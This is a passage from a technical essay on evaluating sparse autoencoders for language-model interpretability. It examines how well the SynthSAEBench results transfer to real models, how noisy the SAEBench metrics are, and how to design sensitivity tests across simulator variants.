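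Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the width, sparsity, correlations, firing strengths and hierarchy of SynthSAEBench, but in every variant each activation was still a weighted sum of fixed feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues' testbed also uses fixed directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that real networks work this way.

Some evidence from language models contradicts it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that some models place the days of the week around a circle. If u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, a day at angle θ on a circle of radius r adds

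r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

to the activation. No single direction stands for "day of the week", and any other perpendicular pair in the same plane describes the circle equally well. The direction match compares each SAE direction with a planted one, so it would need a new definition for such a feature.

A circle is a simple case of a feature manifold, a curve or surface on which one feature's activations lie. Suppose a feature varies continuously around a circle, as the time of day might, and an SAE covers it with n evenly spaced directions, using one at a time. A point halfway between two neighbours is 180/n degrees from each, and the SAE misses a fraction sin²(180°/n) of its squared length. That is 19% with 7 directions and 2% with 20. Training therefore rewards an SAE for using units on the circle that could have represented other features. Some types of SAE might do this more than others,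 and no testbed made of fixed directions would reveal the difference.

Nobody knows what share of a language model's features are curved, and many may be single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their assumption of single directions may not hold for all concepts. They hope to add manifolds to the testbed, though they expect scoring SAEs on them to be difficult. They worry most about "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that they have not thought to model.

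### The argument from failure under ideal conditions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the testbed as a lower-bound test. SAEs are designed to find fixed directions and the testbed is made of them, so a type of SAE that fails there has little chance of working on a language model. The best SAE in the SynthSAEBench study reached an F1 of only 0.88, even though the linear representation hypothesis was true by construction. The hypothesis being false is a common excuse for SAEs' poor results on language models, but it can't be the whole explanation.

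We can use this reasoning to rule out a method, but not to rank the methods that remain. If two types of SAE both partly succeed on the easy problem, it doesn't follow that the better one will stay ahead on a harder problem.

The argument also requires the testbed to be easier than a language model in every respect that matters, and SynthSAEBench may not be. Each feature's largest overlap with another feature averages 0.15. By the researchers' formula, that average would be below 0.1 in a model with 6,000 or more dimensions, even with ten trillion features. A method that fails on the testbed because of crowding could therefore do better on a large model. Korznikov and colleagues' testbed is even more crowded. Applying the argument there would have eliminated BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka and kept only TopK, whose advantage disappeared on a language model.

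### Five claimed matches with language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that results on SynthSAEBench carry over to language models, because the testbed reproduces five patterns that researchers had already reported there:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of feature quality despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well and do poorly on tests of feature quality.
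- SAE units detect features less accurately than classifiers trained with the correct labels.
- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally well.

A match is strong evidence only if the testbed could easily have failed to produce it. The pattern in precision and recall is nearly automatic, since a unit that fires on more inputs usually produces more true positives and more false positives. The gap between SAEs and trained classifiers is also unsurprising on almost any data, because only the classifiers are trained on the labels.

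The Matryoshka result depends more on the testbed's design. The roots of the testbed's 128 trees are its most frequent features, and the smallest nested group in the Matryoshka SAE has 128 units, one for each root. The variant with deeper trees also had 128 roots, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report no variant without trees. On Korznikov and colleagues' testbed, which has no hierarchy, Matryoshka did about as badly as BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Language probably contains hierarchies, so the testbed may be realistic in this respect. But the match mainly shows that the designers of the testbed and of Matryoshka SAEs had the same idea about how features are organized.

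Matching Pursuit provides the most independent match between simulator and language model results. Its good reconstruction was predictable from how it picks units, but its poor feature detection was harder to predict. The language model evidence comes from Chanin's own earlier training runs, so replication by another group would strengthen the case for a match.

BatchTopK and JumpReLU were no longer nearly equal at an L0 of 20 in Korznikov and colleagues' runs on the same testbed. They are not clearly equal on language models either. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *SAEBench* that BatchTopK gave the best reconstruction at an L0 below 100, followed by TopK and then JumpReLU.

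The list also omits a mismatch, TopK's lead on SynthSAEBench, which did not carry over to a language model.

### An improvement that did not clearly transfer

A more direct test is to improve an SAE on the testbed and see whether the improvement holds on a language model. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a search in which Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, equal to that of the trained classifiers, and the direction match from 0.78 to 0.84. One of its changes adds a second encoding step. The SAE encodes the activation, subtracts its own reconstruction, encodes the remaining error, adds 0.3 times the result to the first encoding and selects the active units again.

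According to the post, the version with the 0.3 weight "seems to break" on language models, and with smaller weights the researcher could not tell an improvement from noise. He suspects that Claude adapted the SAE too closely to one synthetic model. These were early trials, and he still expects some of the other changes to help. The third pattern in the list above no longer appears on the testbed, because the improved SAE detects features as well as the classifiers do.

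He could not settle the matter because SAEBench scores vary too much between runs. Testing one change properly would need several seeds and several values of L0, which he says can easily cost more than $1,000.

### How well researchers know the real order

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka had the best scores on five of eight metrics when L0 was between about 40 and 200. Above 200 it often lost that lead. Its advantage on one of the five metrics, spurious correlation removal, did not appear on Pythia-160M. The researchers suspect that a small model represents the tested concepts too weakly. (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the size of their synthetic activations to Pythia-160M.)

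In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin, who worked on both SynthSAEBench and SAEBench, examined six of SAEBench's evaluations:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier for a concept, such as a profession, using only the k most relevant SAE units. It uses 5 datasets.
- Sae-probes does the same with 113 datasets and a more careful fitting procedure.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the N units most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
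- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the N units that matter most to the classifier for one class and measures whether that classifier suffers more than those for other classes.
- Autointerp has one language model describe a unit and another predict from the description when the unit fires.
- RAVEL edits units to change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and leave others, such as its language, alone. It gives a cause score for the intended change, an isolation score for the absence of side effects, and their average.

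Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on one unchanged SAE with 65,000 units, trained on Gemma-2-2b. Any variation in the scores therefore came from the evaluation itself. For two SAEs with one run each, he calculated the smallest reliable difference as

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

where s is the standard deviation over the five runs and 2.78 is the 95% cutoff of the t distribution for an estimate from five values.

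| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 1 unit | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sae-probes, 5 units | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, 1 unit | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 units | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
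| SCR, 10 units | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 units | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 units | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 units | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

At its standard setting of 10 units, TPP averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. By the same formula, two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.04, which is more than the score itself. Repeated runs help. The formula gives a threshold of about 2.3s with three runs of each SAE and 1.5s with five. (Chanin's text gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which are lower than his formula implies.)

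### When each training seed has a different winner

Those thresholds leave out training noise, since a new training seed produces a different SAE. To measure this noise, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2b, with three seeds each. The variants differed only in the number of nested groups sampled at each training step. He compared them on 34 scores, counting each setting of a metric separately.

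On nine of the 34 scores, each of the three seeds produced a different best variant. These included SCR and TPP at their standard settings and sparse probing with one unit. On 16 scores, two seeds produced the same best variant, and on the other nine all three did. If the four variants were equally good, three seeds would produce three different winners with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³, or 0.375, which is about 13 scores. Chanin himself says that nine is no more than chance would produce. Chance would produce unanimous winners on only about two scores, although several of the nine unanimous ones, such as squared error and explained variance, measure nearly the same thing.

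He also calculated how much of each score's variation came from the variant, the training seed, and changes between checkpoints. The variant accounted for more than 20% on only seven scores. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three were sae-probes with one unit, sae-probes with five units, and the RAVEL average. For most of the other scores, a researcher who trained each variant once would pick a winner largely by luck.

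In a separate comparison of very different SAEs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka at an L0 of 50 and 100, the scores gave moderately similar rankings, with an average Spearman correlation of +0.44. (Spearman's correlation, like tau, compares two rankings and runs from 1 to −1.) For the four similar Matryoshka variants, the average was +0.08, and the correlation between sparse probing with one unit and with ten units was −0.4. Four SAEs are too few for precise correlations, but noise would produce this contrast if the Matryoshka variants were nearly equal.

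### Two metrics that fail against planted truth

Low noise doesn't guarantee that a metric measures quality, so Chanin also tested three metrics on SynthSAEBench, where he could compute the true direction match. He trained 35 SAEs, covering five types at seven values of L0. For features that the SAEs had room to learn, sparse probing correlated with the direction match at between +0.48 and +0.87, depending on the task and the number of units. TPP at its standard setting correlated at −0.03. SCR correlated at +0.65 with 10 units but −0.64 with 500. On SCR with 10 units, 11 of the trained SAEs also scored higher than a perfect SAE built from the planted features.

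Part of this evidence is circular as a check of SynthSAEBench against language models, because the planted truth assumes fixed directions. The SCR result also depends on the simulator variant. At 10 units, SCR's correlation with the direction match was +0.90 when Chanin made firing strengths vary more, and −0.10 when he made features fire 1.5 times as often. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so these values are rough.

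But SCR and TPP also failed a test on Gemma-2-2b that does not use planted features. At 500 units, both scores fell as training continued, so a partly trained SAE would look better than a finished one. At its standard setting, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin recommends using neither metric. Matryoshka had led on five metrics, including these two. The other three are RAVEL; sparse probing, whose scores differed little between SAE types; and a test for feature absorption, which Matryoshka's design is meant to reduce.

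He rates sae-probes as the most reliable metric he tested, but its score doesn't depend on the SAE's decoder. When he shuffled the decoder's directions among the units, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, while the RAVEL average fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A ranking by sae-probes therefore can't confirm a ranking by direction match, which depends only on the decoder.

### How much survival adds

Survival across variants removes one reason for doubt, that the ranking came from an arbitrary setting of the simulator. It leaves the doubt about shared assumptions untouched, and a simple calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose method A beats method B in simulation. Let q be the probability that the simulator's basic assumption holds on the real system, and p the probability that A is really better if it does. If the assumption fails, suppose the simulations give no information, so the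 chance that A is better is one half. The overall probability that A is better is then

qp + (1 − q)/2

With invented values of q = 0.6 and p = 0.8 after one variant, the overall probability is 0.68. Testing more variants might raise p almost to 1, but the overall probability would never exceed 0.8.

Suppose the researcher stops after one variant and runs a test on the real system that identifies the better method only 70% of the time. If this test also favors A, the probability rises from 0.68 to 0.83, which is higher than any number of simulator variants could achieve alone. This calculation assumes that the real test's errors are independent of the simulator's. A metric that researchers chose because it agreed with SynthSAEBench may share some of that testbed's errors, in which case its agreement would be weaker evidence.

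## How should a sensitivity test for interpretability methods be designed?

A researcher should make most of the decisions in a sensitivity test before training any method, because someone who has already seen the scores can nearly always justify the choices that favor one of them. A workable order is:

1. State the claim and the score that will decide it.
2. Choose the design factors.
3. Set a range for each factor and write down the reason for it.
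4. Choose the simulator variants within those ranges.
5. Fix how much tuning each method gets.
6. Run several seeds of every method on every variant.
7. Report where the order holds and where it breaks.

SAEs make a good worked example because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that training one on their testbed takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100, an Nvidia data-center GPU.

### The claim and the score

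Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much freedom a vague plan leaves in the analysis. They reanalyzed in 288 ways a finished comparison of 13 methods for predicting patient survival on 18 real datasets. The analyses covered every combination of nine selections of datasets, two scores, four ways to fill in missing results and four ways to aggregate scores across datasets.

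Eight methods came first in at least one analysis, and another four reached second place. Ten came last or tied for last in at least one. Even the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a baseline that uses no information about the individual patient, could rank third. The choice of score and the selection of datasets changed the rankings most.

A researcher would not have to try all 288 combinations to get a flattering result. Nießl and colleagues changed one choice at a time and kept whatever helped a given method. Eleven of the 13 methods needed at most two changes to reach the best result this process found for them. The differences between many of these methods were small, which probably made the ranking easier to change than most.

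Morris and colleagues recommend planning and reporting a simulation study under five headings, abbreviated ADEMP: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods, and performance measures. An estimand is the quantity that a method is supposed to estimate.

| Heading | Example for a test of SAEs |
|---|---|
| Aims | Find out whether Matryoshka beats BatchTopK throughout a stated region of settings |
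| Data-generating mechanisms | Variants that differ in hidden dimension, sparsity, correlation and nonlinearity |
| Estimands | When each of the 4,096 most frequent planted features fires |
| Methods | Five types of SAE with 4,096 units each, the same L0 and the same tuning budget |
| Performance measures | Average F1 over those features, with its standard error |

The third heading would have helped with the disagreement over SynthSAEBench, where the two groups scored different sets of planted features.

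### Factors and ranges

*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025) separates properties of the data that a user can observe from those the user can't. Someone choosing an SAE for a language model can look up the model's hidden dimension but not how strongly its features are correlated. If the ranking of methods changes with hidden dimension, the user can still find the recommendation for a model of that size. If it changes with correlation, the user doesn't know which recommendation applies. A claimed ranking therefore has to hold across the whole plausible range of the unknown factors.

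The best ranges for a simulator's settings come from measurements. The most careful study that Morris and colleagues reviewed, on methods for combining the results of medical trials, took its settings from 14,886 published analyses. SynthSAEBench bases one setting on measurements, the size of its activations. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the amount of superposition.

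A test of SAEs meant for Gemma-2-2b might start from these ranges:

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | 576 | 768 | 1,152 | Feature overlap that Gemma-2-2b would have with a trillion, a billion or a million features |
| Active features per input | 17 | 34 | 51 | Half the default to one and a half times the default |
| Typical correlation | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | Provisional, until someone measures how often labeled concepts occur together |
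| Share of curved features | 0 | 5% | 20% | A guess |

The first row is the easiest to defend. In the approximation that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso derive, the average largest overlap between features is proportional to

√(ln N / D)

where N is the number of features and D the hidden dimension. The default testbed matches Gemma-2-2b only if the model has about a billion features. Nobody knows the real number, but it matters little. With a trillion features the overlap would be √(12/9), or about 1.15, times as large, and with a million it would be √(6/9), or about 0.82, times as large. On the testbed, hidden dimensions from 576 to 1,152 reproduce that whole range. A model with 6,000 dimensions would have less overlap than this, and matching it would take a hidden dimension above about 1,700, which is beyond the published sweep.

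The other rows have weaker support. Estimating the number of active features from a trained SAE would be circular, because the SAE's own L0 largely determines the answer. Researchers could estimate correlations from text by labeling concepts and counting how often they occur together, but concepts that people can label may not be typical. The existing generator also can't produce the high value in the third row, because its correlations level off at about 0.08. A researcher should therefore measure each property in the generated data instead of assuming it matches the setting.

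SynthSAEBench has no setting for nonlinearity. The simplest way to add one would be to place some features on circles, as some language models do with the days of the week. Computing F1 only on the remaining features would keep the score comparable across variants. For attribution methods, the corresponding factor to vary is the rule that produces the labels.

The number of features is a poor choice for a fifth factor. It barely affects overlap, and with a million features the generator produces only about 7,000 activations per second, so generating the data for one SAE would take about eight hours.

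### Sweeps, grids and samples

The common design that needs the fewest variants starts from a base variant and changes one factor at a time, as the published SynthSAEBench sweeps do. With four factors at three levels each, it needs 9 variants, while a full grid needs 81. It misses any change in the method ranking that occurs only in the other 72 combinations.

Suppose method A's lead over method B, in invented F1 scores, depends on hidden dimension and correlation:

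| A's lead over B | Low correlation | High correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wide testbed | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Narrow testbed | 0.08 | −0.06 |

A sweep that changes one factor at a time from the wide testbed with low correlation covers three of the four cells, and A leads in all three. Narrowing the testbed reduces A's lead by 0.02, and raising the correlation reduces it by 0.03. With both changes, A trails by 0.06, whereas it would lead by 0.05 if the two effects added up. Only a design that changes both factors together can show this.

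Pawel, Kook and Reeve showed that one method's advantage over another can depend on several simulator conditions occurring together. They invented a prediction method, AINET, that they had no reason to think better than the methods they compared it with, and it did not beat logistic regression under their registered plan. After they changed the simulator, AINET beat logistic regression when few variables affected the outcome, one effect was nonlinear and there were few events per variable.

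Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain geometrically how little a one-at-a-time sweep covers. If the factor ranges are the sides of a cube with the base variant at its center, moving one factor to the end of its range reaches the middle of a face but never a corner. Every variant therefore lies within the ball that touches the faces. That ball fills about half of the cube with three factors, 31% with four and 0.25% with ten. The sweep covers only a few lines inside the ball, a shape that *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) calls a "hypercross".

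Morris and colleagues prefer to vary factors together. For researchers who can only vary one factor at a time, they suggest using that sweep to predict the result at an untested combination, then running the combination to check. In their example, the sweep predicts 0.05 but the result is −0.06, which shows that the sweep can't be trusted. With five types of SAE and five seeds, checking one extra variant means training 25 SAEs, which takes 6 to 8 GPU hours. None of the 100 studies they reviewed made such a check.

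A standard statistical design includes every combination of levels for any two of the four factors, using nine variants, the same number as the one-at-a-time sweep. With the levels numbered 0, 1 and 2, the design takes all nine combinations of the first two factors, a and b. The third factor is the remainder when a + b is divided by 3, and the fourth is the remainder when a + 2b is divided by 3.

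A space-filling sample spreads its variants over the whole region. The usual method is Latin hypercube sampling, which *Sensitivity Analysis for Computationally Expensive Models using Optimization and Objective-oriented Surrogate Approximations* (2014) recommends when each run takes a lot of computation. For 20 variants, this method divides each factor's range into 20 slices and takes one value from each, so it tests 20 values of every factor, while a grid tests three.

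The table gives the compute time for five types of SAE and five seeds, at 15 to 20 minutes per SAE. The last column gives the chance of finding a ranking flip that occurs only when two particular factors are each at a particular extreme, such as a narrow testbed with high correlation, whatever the values of the other two factors.

| Design | Variants | SAEs | GPU hours | Chance of finding the flip |
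|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 9 | 225 | 56–75 | 0 |
| Balanced set of nine | 9 | 225 | 56–75 | Certain |
| Space-filling sample | 20 | 500 | 125–167 | About 90% |
| Full grid | 81 | 2,025 | 506–675 | Certain |

The chance of finding the flip is about 90% if it occupies one-ninth of the region and the 20 variants are independent random draws, since the chance of missing it is then (8/9)^20. A Latin hypercube should do about as well or slightly better. If the flip occurs only when three factors are at their extremes, the 20 variants find it about half the time and the balanced set of nine finds it only one time in three. Wide testbeds need more training samples and narrow ones fewer, so the totals stay roughly right.

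The balanced set of nine variants is the best first pass, but it gives little information about how common flips are, which the sample can estimate. If A beats B on all 20 sampled variants, we can be 95% confident that B wins in less than about 14% of the region, because a larger share would produce at least one flip in more than 95% of such samples. The share of the region where B wins depends on how the researcher scales the factors, such as whether hidden dimensions are spaced evenly or by ratio.

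If the ranking flips in a sampled variant, the researcher still has to find the cause. One way is to take that variant and reset one factor at a time to its base value. With four factors, this adds 100 SAEs, or 25 to 33 GPU hours. The Morris design already includes one-at-a-time changes, which it makes in small sweeps from several starting points. Four starting points would also need 20 variants, but *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026) points out that the standard version covers the region poorly and repeats some points.

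### Tuning

A method's best settings may differ between variants. If nobody retunes, the test shows what happens to users who keep the published settings, but it favors methods whose inventors tuned them on something like the base variant. If researchers retune on every variant using the ground truth, they learn the best each method can do, but no user of a real language model could reproduce that tuning.

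The fairest compromise is to give every method the same number of trials on each variant and to select the best trial using only signals that a user would also have, such as the number of dead units. Reconstruction error is a risky signal because at a low L0 it rewards SAEs that mix features. Running five trials for each type of SAE on each of 20 variants would add 500 SAEs and double the compute. Retuning only the variants where the method ranking flips would take less compute. If retuning restores the original ranking, the flip came from the settings and not from the method.

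L0 is the hardest setting to choose because users have no reliable way to tell which value is best. Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on F1 is much larger at an L0 of 25 than at 20, and when each SAE type uses the better of the two values for it, the lead is 0.061. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso publish both sets of results because users can choose the L0 where their SAE works best, but on a real model users can't tell which L0 that is. A sensitivity test should therefore fix a rule for choosing L0 in advance and repeat the main comparison at a second value.

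Keeping L0 the same across SAE types takes some engineering, because BatchTopK sets its L0 directly while L1 and JumpReLU SAEs reach theirs through a penalty whose effect changes with the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until the SAE reaches the target L0. Without one, a change in the testbed could change the L0 of some types and not others, and the effect of that difference would look like a ranking flip.

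Pawel, Kook and Reeve list selective tuning as a questionable research practice. For example, researchers may tune the method they favor and leave competing methods at their default settings. This can happen without intent to deceive, since people know their own method best.

### Seeds, controls and failed runs

SAEs on SynthSAEBench may need fewer than five seeds. On the default testbed, the standard error of the F1 gap between two SAE types is at most about 0.003 with five seeds and 0.005 with two, while most gaps of interest are larger than 0.02. With two seeds each, the same 500 SAEs could cover 50 variants. A ranking flip that occupies 5% of the region would then be missed about 8% of the time, compared with 36% for 20 variants.

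Noise may be greater at the edges of the region, so a pilot should measure it there first. Pawel, Kook and Reeve ran 100 pilot repetitions per condition and used the largest variance they found to calculate that they needed 2,000 repetitions. They also warn against adding repetitions until one method wins, because this inflates the rate of false findings. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting a rule in advance, such as adding a fixed number of seeds to every variant where the gap between methods is below two standard errors, and following it whichever method is ahead.

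The test should also generate a new testbed for each seed. The standard SynthSAEBench model uses a single fixed draw of feature directions, so training several SAEs on it does not show whether the method ranking depends on that draw.

Every variant should include controls, such as the random-weight, shuffled-decoder and perfect SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. These require no training, so they add almost no compute. If the trained SAEs barely beat the random-weight SAE on a variant, their ranking on that variant means little.

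Some runs will fail. *Tidy simulation* notes that a model may turn out to be incompatible with a particular way of generating data. Excluding failed runs can favor the method that fails most, because that method is then scored only on the easier cases. The plan should state how failed runs will be scored, and the report should give the number of failures for each method.

### Unseen variants

A method's inventors can adapt it to any variant they can test on, even without meaning to. Bartoš and colleagues propose that different researchers build the generators and the methods, and that each new method be run on existing generators. Pawel, Kook and Reeve describe a study in which one group simulated the data and another analyzed them. If two groups already have testbeds, each can run the other's methods on its own, as in the swap of study designs in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation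 of newly proposed methods*.

Holding out variants for a final test is easier with a generator than with real data, because the generator can produce new variants at any time. Researchers can publish the region and the rule for sampling it, freeze the methods, and only then draw the final test variants, using a seed that nobody could have known in advance, such as the result of a public lottery. Setting variants aside for development makes the final estimate less precise. If 10 of 20 variants are used for development, finding no flips in the other 10 only shows, with 95% confidence, that rankings flip in less than about 26% of the region.

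New variants from the same region catch methods that have adapted to particular settings, but not methods that have adapted to the generator's equations. To catch the latter, a different group should write at least one mechanism that the methods' developers have not seen, for example features on a sphere when the open variants have features on circles.

The analysis can also be blind. One person replaces the method names with letters, and the others decide how to treat failures and ties before learning which letter is which. Registering the plan publicly also helps, although Pawel, Kook and Reeve concede that a researcher could run the simulations first and register the plan afterwards.

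### Reporting

For each pair of methods A and B in the claim, the report should list every variant with its factor values, the gap between A and B, and the standard error of that gap. Each variant then counts as a win for A, a win for B or undecided. A made-up summary might read: "A beat B on 17 of 20 variants, two were undecided, and B won on one, which had a hidden dimension of 590 and a typical correlation of 0.18." Kendall's tau and interaction scores can summarize the other methods but can't replace the list.

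Bartoš and colleagues point out that anyone can improve a method's average rank by adding many similar conditions that suit it. A space-filling sample makes this harder because a sampling rule, not a person, chooses the simulator variants.

They also think that a benchmark should aim to rule out clearly poor methods rather than identify the best one. This fits the results for SAEs, where L1 trailed BatchTopK and JumpReLU on F1 by wide margins on the default testbed, but the order of BatchTopK and JumpReLU depended on details. A sensitivity test with 20 variants can identify a clearly poor method much more easily than it can rank two close ones.

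### If the ranges are wide enough, every ranking flips

A sensitivity test can be informative even with wide ranges, because some rankings are very hard to reverse. One example is the lead of the gene-network methods that were told which gene each experiment had knocked down. But a critic could fairly say that almost any two methods will change places somewhere if the ranges are wide enough. L1 SAEs, for instance, had the best direction match on SynthSAEBench once the spread of firing strengths was extreme, and few people would choose an SAE for that reason.

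A reversal should count against a ranking only if it occurs under simulator settings that someone has defended as plausible. Morris and colleagues also see a use for unrealistic settings, which show when and how a method fails. Results from those settings belong in a separate table.

People will then try to influence the choice of region. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modelers may "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs until the output looks acceptable, and they want auditors to check for ranges that are too wide as well as too narrow. In a comparison of methods, the inventor of the leading method benefits from narrow ranges and a rival benefits from wide ones. One solution is for both to propose and justify ranges before the test, which then covers everything either of them defends.

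Reporting the simulator settings at which the ranking changes also makes the choice of which range of settings to test less important. Suppose method A's lead over method B disappears when the typical correlation between features reaches 0.15. Someone who thinks language models never reach that value can keep using A, and someone who disagrees has a reason to measure the correlations, at least for concepts that people can label.
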